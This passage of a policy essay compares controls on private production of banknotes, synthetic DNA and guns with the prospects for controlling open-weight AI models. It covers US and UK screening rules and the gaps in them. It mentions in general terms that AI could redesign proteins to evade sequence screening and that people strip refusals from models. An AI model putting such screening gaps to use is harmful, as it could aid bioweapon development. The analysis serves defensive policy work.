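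Comparison with known sequences may also miss some dangerous proteins, because an AI system may be able to redesign a protein so that it keeps its harmful function while its sequence no longer resembles the original. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* quotes a similar warning from the scientists David Baker and George Church about proteins designed from scratch. To catch such proteins, screening programs have to predict what a sequence does, which is harder than finding a match.

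Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, 28 in every 100 suppliers would still let it through. A buyer who knew which suppliers these were could order from them, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep buyers unsure. A supplier that refuses an order can also report it, which gives police a chance to act before the buyer succeeds elsewhere.

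### What benchtop synthesisers change

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the laboratory, so no outside supplier has to see the sequence. NTI (2023), a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, lists speed and confidentiality as likely benefits for customers. Owners of private AI models often want the same things. A manufacturer's announcement in The Scientist, *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*, presents its machine as a move from central supply to local production for laboratories in Latin America, South Korea and Japan that are far from the main suppliers.

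So far, price and performance have limited who can misuse these machines. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists DNA Script's 2021 machine at $292,000, more than a hundred times the price of the gaming card that runs a 32-billion-parameter model. The machine makes pieces of up to 120 base pairs, while a bacterial genome has more than a million. IFP judged that assembling such short pieces into a viral genome would be very difficult. NTI also noted errors in the finished DNA and the limits of automated assembly.

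These limits are becoming less reassuring. Two companies on IFP's list claim that machines they are developing will make gene-length DNA. Monrad and colleagues write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They consider securing benchtop machines necessary to meet their targets, but as far as they can tell, "not a single person works on this full-time".

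People have proposed controls on DNA synthesizers at three stages. NTI recommends that manufacturers rigorously check anyone who wants to buy or use a machine. The machine can also screen each sequence and refuse to make dangerous ones. Finally, suppliers can check who buys the reagents, the chemicals the machine uses up. The manufacturer checks a machine's buyer once, but laboratories must keep buying reagents, so the supplier can check again months later whether the laboratory still exists and who works there.

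Rossa (2026), in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, surveyed eleven families of machines from nine companies, some still in development. He found that export controls cover the equipment but not the reagents, and that every machine able to make at least 1,500 base pairs with little skill or effort from the user depends on proprietary supplies. If that is right, a few manufacturers could check most buyers of reagents for the most worrying machines. But this is a short hackathon paper, and the pattern would change if another company began selling compatible reagents.

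### US and UK rules in late 2026

The American government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government revised the guidance in 2023 and then made screening a condition of federal research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government page, records that the conditions also covered benchtop machines. An executive order of May 5, 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left its future uncertain for a year and a half.

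The White House issued the replacement DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, verify the screening programs and test whether they can be evaded.

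A benchtop DNA synthesiser must not run any job that a verified screening program has not authorised. It can work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified. Some people propose similar controls for AI chips, but screening DNA is much easier. The synthesiser only has to send a sequence to a program that checks it for known dangers, whereas an AI chip would have to determine what a calculation is for.

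A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to monitor their own laboratories. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's main gap is that it does not bind laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding, so a supplier with only private customers can continue without screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, describes other weaknesses that biosecurity experts see. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders below the limit of 50, which a buyer could spread among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers new machines but not the many already in use. It encourages but does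 not require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

Congress could extend screening to everyone. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. NTI wants sponsors to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. California's legislature has considered a similar state bill. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

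The UK Government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, covers everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but a later UK Government policy paper confirms that it is not compulsory. In August 2026, ministers were considering changing the law to require screening, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

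American rules could affect suppliers abroad even without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt screening so they can sell in the American market. This is plausible for a large supplier with many university customers, but less plausible for a small one that sells only in its own country.

There is no figure for DNA comparable to the counterfeit statistics. Attacks with synthetic pathogens are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that screening works. NIST's planned tests could at least measure how often suppliers catch a disguised order. Outsiders have been unable to make a similar measurement of the banknote system because of its secrecy.

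### Gun kits and printed parts

American gun control relies heavily on licensed businesses. Under federal law, a licensed manufacturer puts a serial number on each gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. A licensed dealer checks the buyer's background and keeps a record of the sale. When police recover a gun, federal officials can use the serial number to trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer to the first buyer. They often can't trace it further if it was later sold privately or stolen.

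Federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use without a serial number. This mattered little when making one took a workshop and considerable skill. Then companies began selling kits with a nearly finished frame, which a buyer could complete at home with common tools. The sellers argued that an unfinished frame was not yet a firearm, so they sold kits without serial numbers or background checks. People with 3D printers can make a frame from a downloaded file, without a kit.

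Police submitted about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to government figures cited in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The figures count only guns that police recovered and reported. Some of the increase may come from police learning to recognise and report them, but an increase that large almost certainly reflects wider use as well. The figures also combine guns built from kits with printed guns, so they do not show how much 3D printing contributed.

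In 2022, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule that treats some kits and unfinished frames as firearms. Their sellers must hold a licence, mark the products with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. A licensed dealer who takes in a home-made gun must also mark it. Manufacturers and owners challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in March 2025. The Court held only that the rule can lawfully apply to some products, such as a kit that a buyer can finish quickly, and left harder cases for later.

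The tracing figures in the opinion end before the rule took effect, so they show the extent of the problem but not whether the rule reduced it. The rule is well suited to kits, because a company has to sell and ship each one. It does much less about someone who prints a frame at home, since that person may never deal with a licensed seller.

Bills that state legislators introduced in 2026 would require 3D printers to recognise gun files and block them. This would be much harder than recognising banknotes, which copiers do by detecting a pattern that central banks put in every protected note. People who share gun designs have no reason to mark them, so the printer would have to recognise a gun part from its shape. Designs vary, and many parts look like ordinary brackets or tubes. A program strict enough to catch new designs would also block harmless objects.

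Printer owners could also object on privacy grounds. If printers checked each job with an online service, the service's operator would see everything people print, including companies' unreleased products. Printers already in homes and schools would not have the blocking feature, and some run on public code that their owners can change. A blocking law could still stop a curious teenager with a new printer and a well-known file, but it would be unlikely to stop someone determined to make a gun.

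### Four conditions for controlling a private machine

These cases suggest four conditions that make private production easier to control. The table compares them, with open-weight models in the last row.

| Product | Few manufacturers | Recognisable forbidden output | Controlled materials | Traceable products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Leading makers of printers and software cooperate | Yes, central banks mark the notes | Weak, because people can reuse genuine notes | Fakes reach shops and banks, but do not name their maker |
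| DNA | Few makers of benchtop machines | Partly, through lists of dangerous sequences | Promising where reagents are proprietary | Suppliers keep records of orders |
| Firearms | Kit sellers are identifiable; 3D printers are widespread | Parts vary and resemble other objects | Ammunition and some metal parts | Serial numbers, except on most home-made guns |
| Open-weight models | Few leading developers and chipmakers, but many people who alter models | Rarely | Electricity, once the owner has a machine | Only sometimes |

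Open-weight models seem to do well on the first condition. Only a few developers publish models near the frontier, and only a few companies design the best AI chips, so a government could convene them all. However, copier makers were useful to central banks because copiers come with detection code that hardly anyone rewrites. Models also come with built-in refusals, but someone who alters a model can post the altered version for everybody, whereas altering a copier changes only that machine.

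Models differ most from banknotes on the second condition. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to print a realistic $20 note, so a copier can block all such copies, regardless of who is making them or why. But most harmful text has a lawful counterpart. A fraudulent email, for example, may be word for word the same as a real one. DNA suppliers face similar ambiguity, so they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. A program on a private machine can require the same information, but it has no independent way to check it.

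Synthetic child sexual abuse images are an exception because they are illegal whatever the user's purpose. An image generator could block them by default, much as a copier blocks banknotes, which might stop some casual users. Unlike the copier, it would have to recognise new images that carry no hidden mark, and an owner could choose a program without the filter. Offenders already prefer modified models, which suggests that many of them have chosen unfiltered programs.

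Models barely meet the third condition. A DNA synthesiser needs reagents and a gun needs ammunition, and each purchase is another chance for a seller to ask questions or for a government to require sellers to ask them. Once the owner has bought the machine, a model needs only electricity. A chip licence that has to be renewed would in effect create an artificial supply that runs out, with the dangers of abuse already described. Rented computing comes closest to a natural supply of this kind, because the customer has to keep paying a company that can stop the service.

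The fourth condition depends on what people do with a model's output. Shops and banks usually find a fake note within months because it has to circulate. An attack on a company's network also leaves traces with the victim that rarely identify the model. But a set of instructions can stay on its owner's disk, and generated text can be pasted into a letter without any sign of its origin. Finding a product is also easier than finding its maker. A bank can remove a counterfeit from circulation without learning who printed it, but a company that detects an attack cannot undo the theft of its data.

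### Controls at the point of use

In all three cases, controls outside the private machine seem at least as useful as controls inside it. Shops and banks reject fake notes whichever printer made them. A seller of gun kits can refuse a buyer before the buyer starts building. A DNA supplier can refuse an order even if the customer planned it on a private computer.

The DNA case matters most for open-weight models, because someone who gets help with a dangerous virus from a privately run model still needs biological material. The November 2026 policy requires federally funded universities to buy from suppliers that check orders. A person using private money can still look for a supplier that doesn't, so the policy also leaves a gap in the oversight of privately run models.

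Other suppliers can help too, and Monrad and colleagues plan to extend their work to contract laboratories (which carry out experiments for customers), automated laboratories, and sellers of live pathogens and plasmids (small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes). They also want better ways to pass warnings to the police. One odd order may mean nothing, but a customer refused by a DNA company could approach a contract laboratory days later, and neither company would see the pattern alone. Sharing such reports would expose some innocent researchers to suspicion, so the police would need to treat a report as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of wrongdoing.

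Gronvall also argues for putting more resources into vaccines and hospital preparation, since people can alter organisms without synthetic DNA. These measures help against natural outbreaks too, so they are worth having even if nobody ever misuses a model to make a pathogen.

Fraud and hacking can be limited by protecting their targets. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and a company can limit what an intruder reaches with one stolen password. Better security features similarly made banknotes harder to counterfeit without restricting the counterfeiter's printer. Software defenses need updating more often, because a banknote design can last for years, while a model may find new flaws in a program every week.

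Some harms can't be detected through outside transactions or communications. Someone who generates abuse images for private viewing buys nothing, contacts no victim and sends nothing over a network. Once that person has the model, even perfect checks at banks, DNA suppliers and company networks would not detect what they do.
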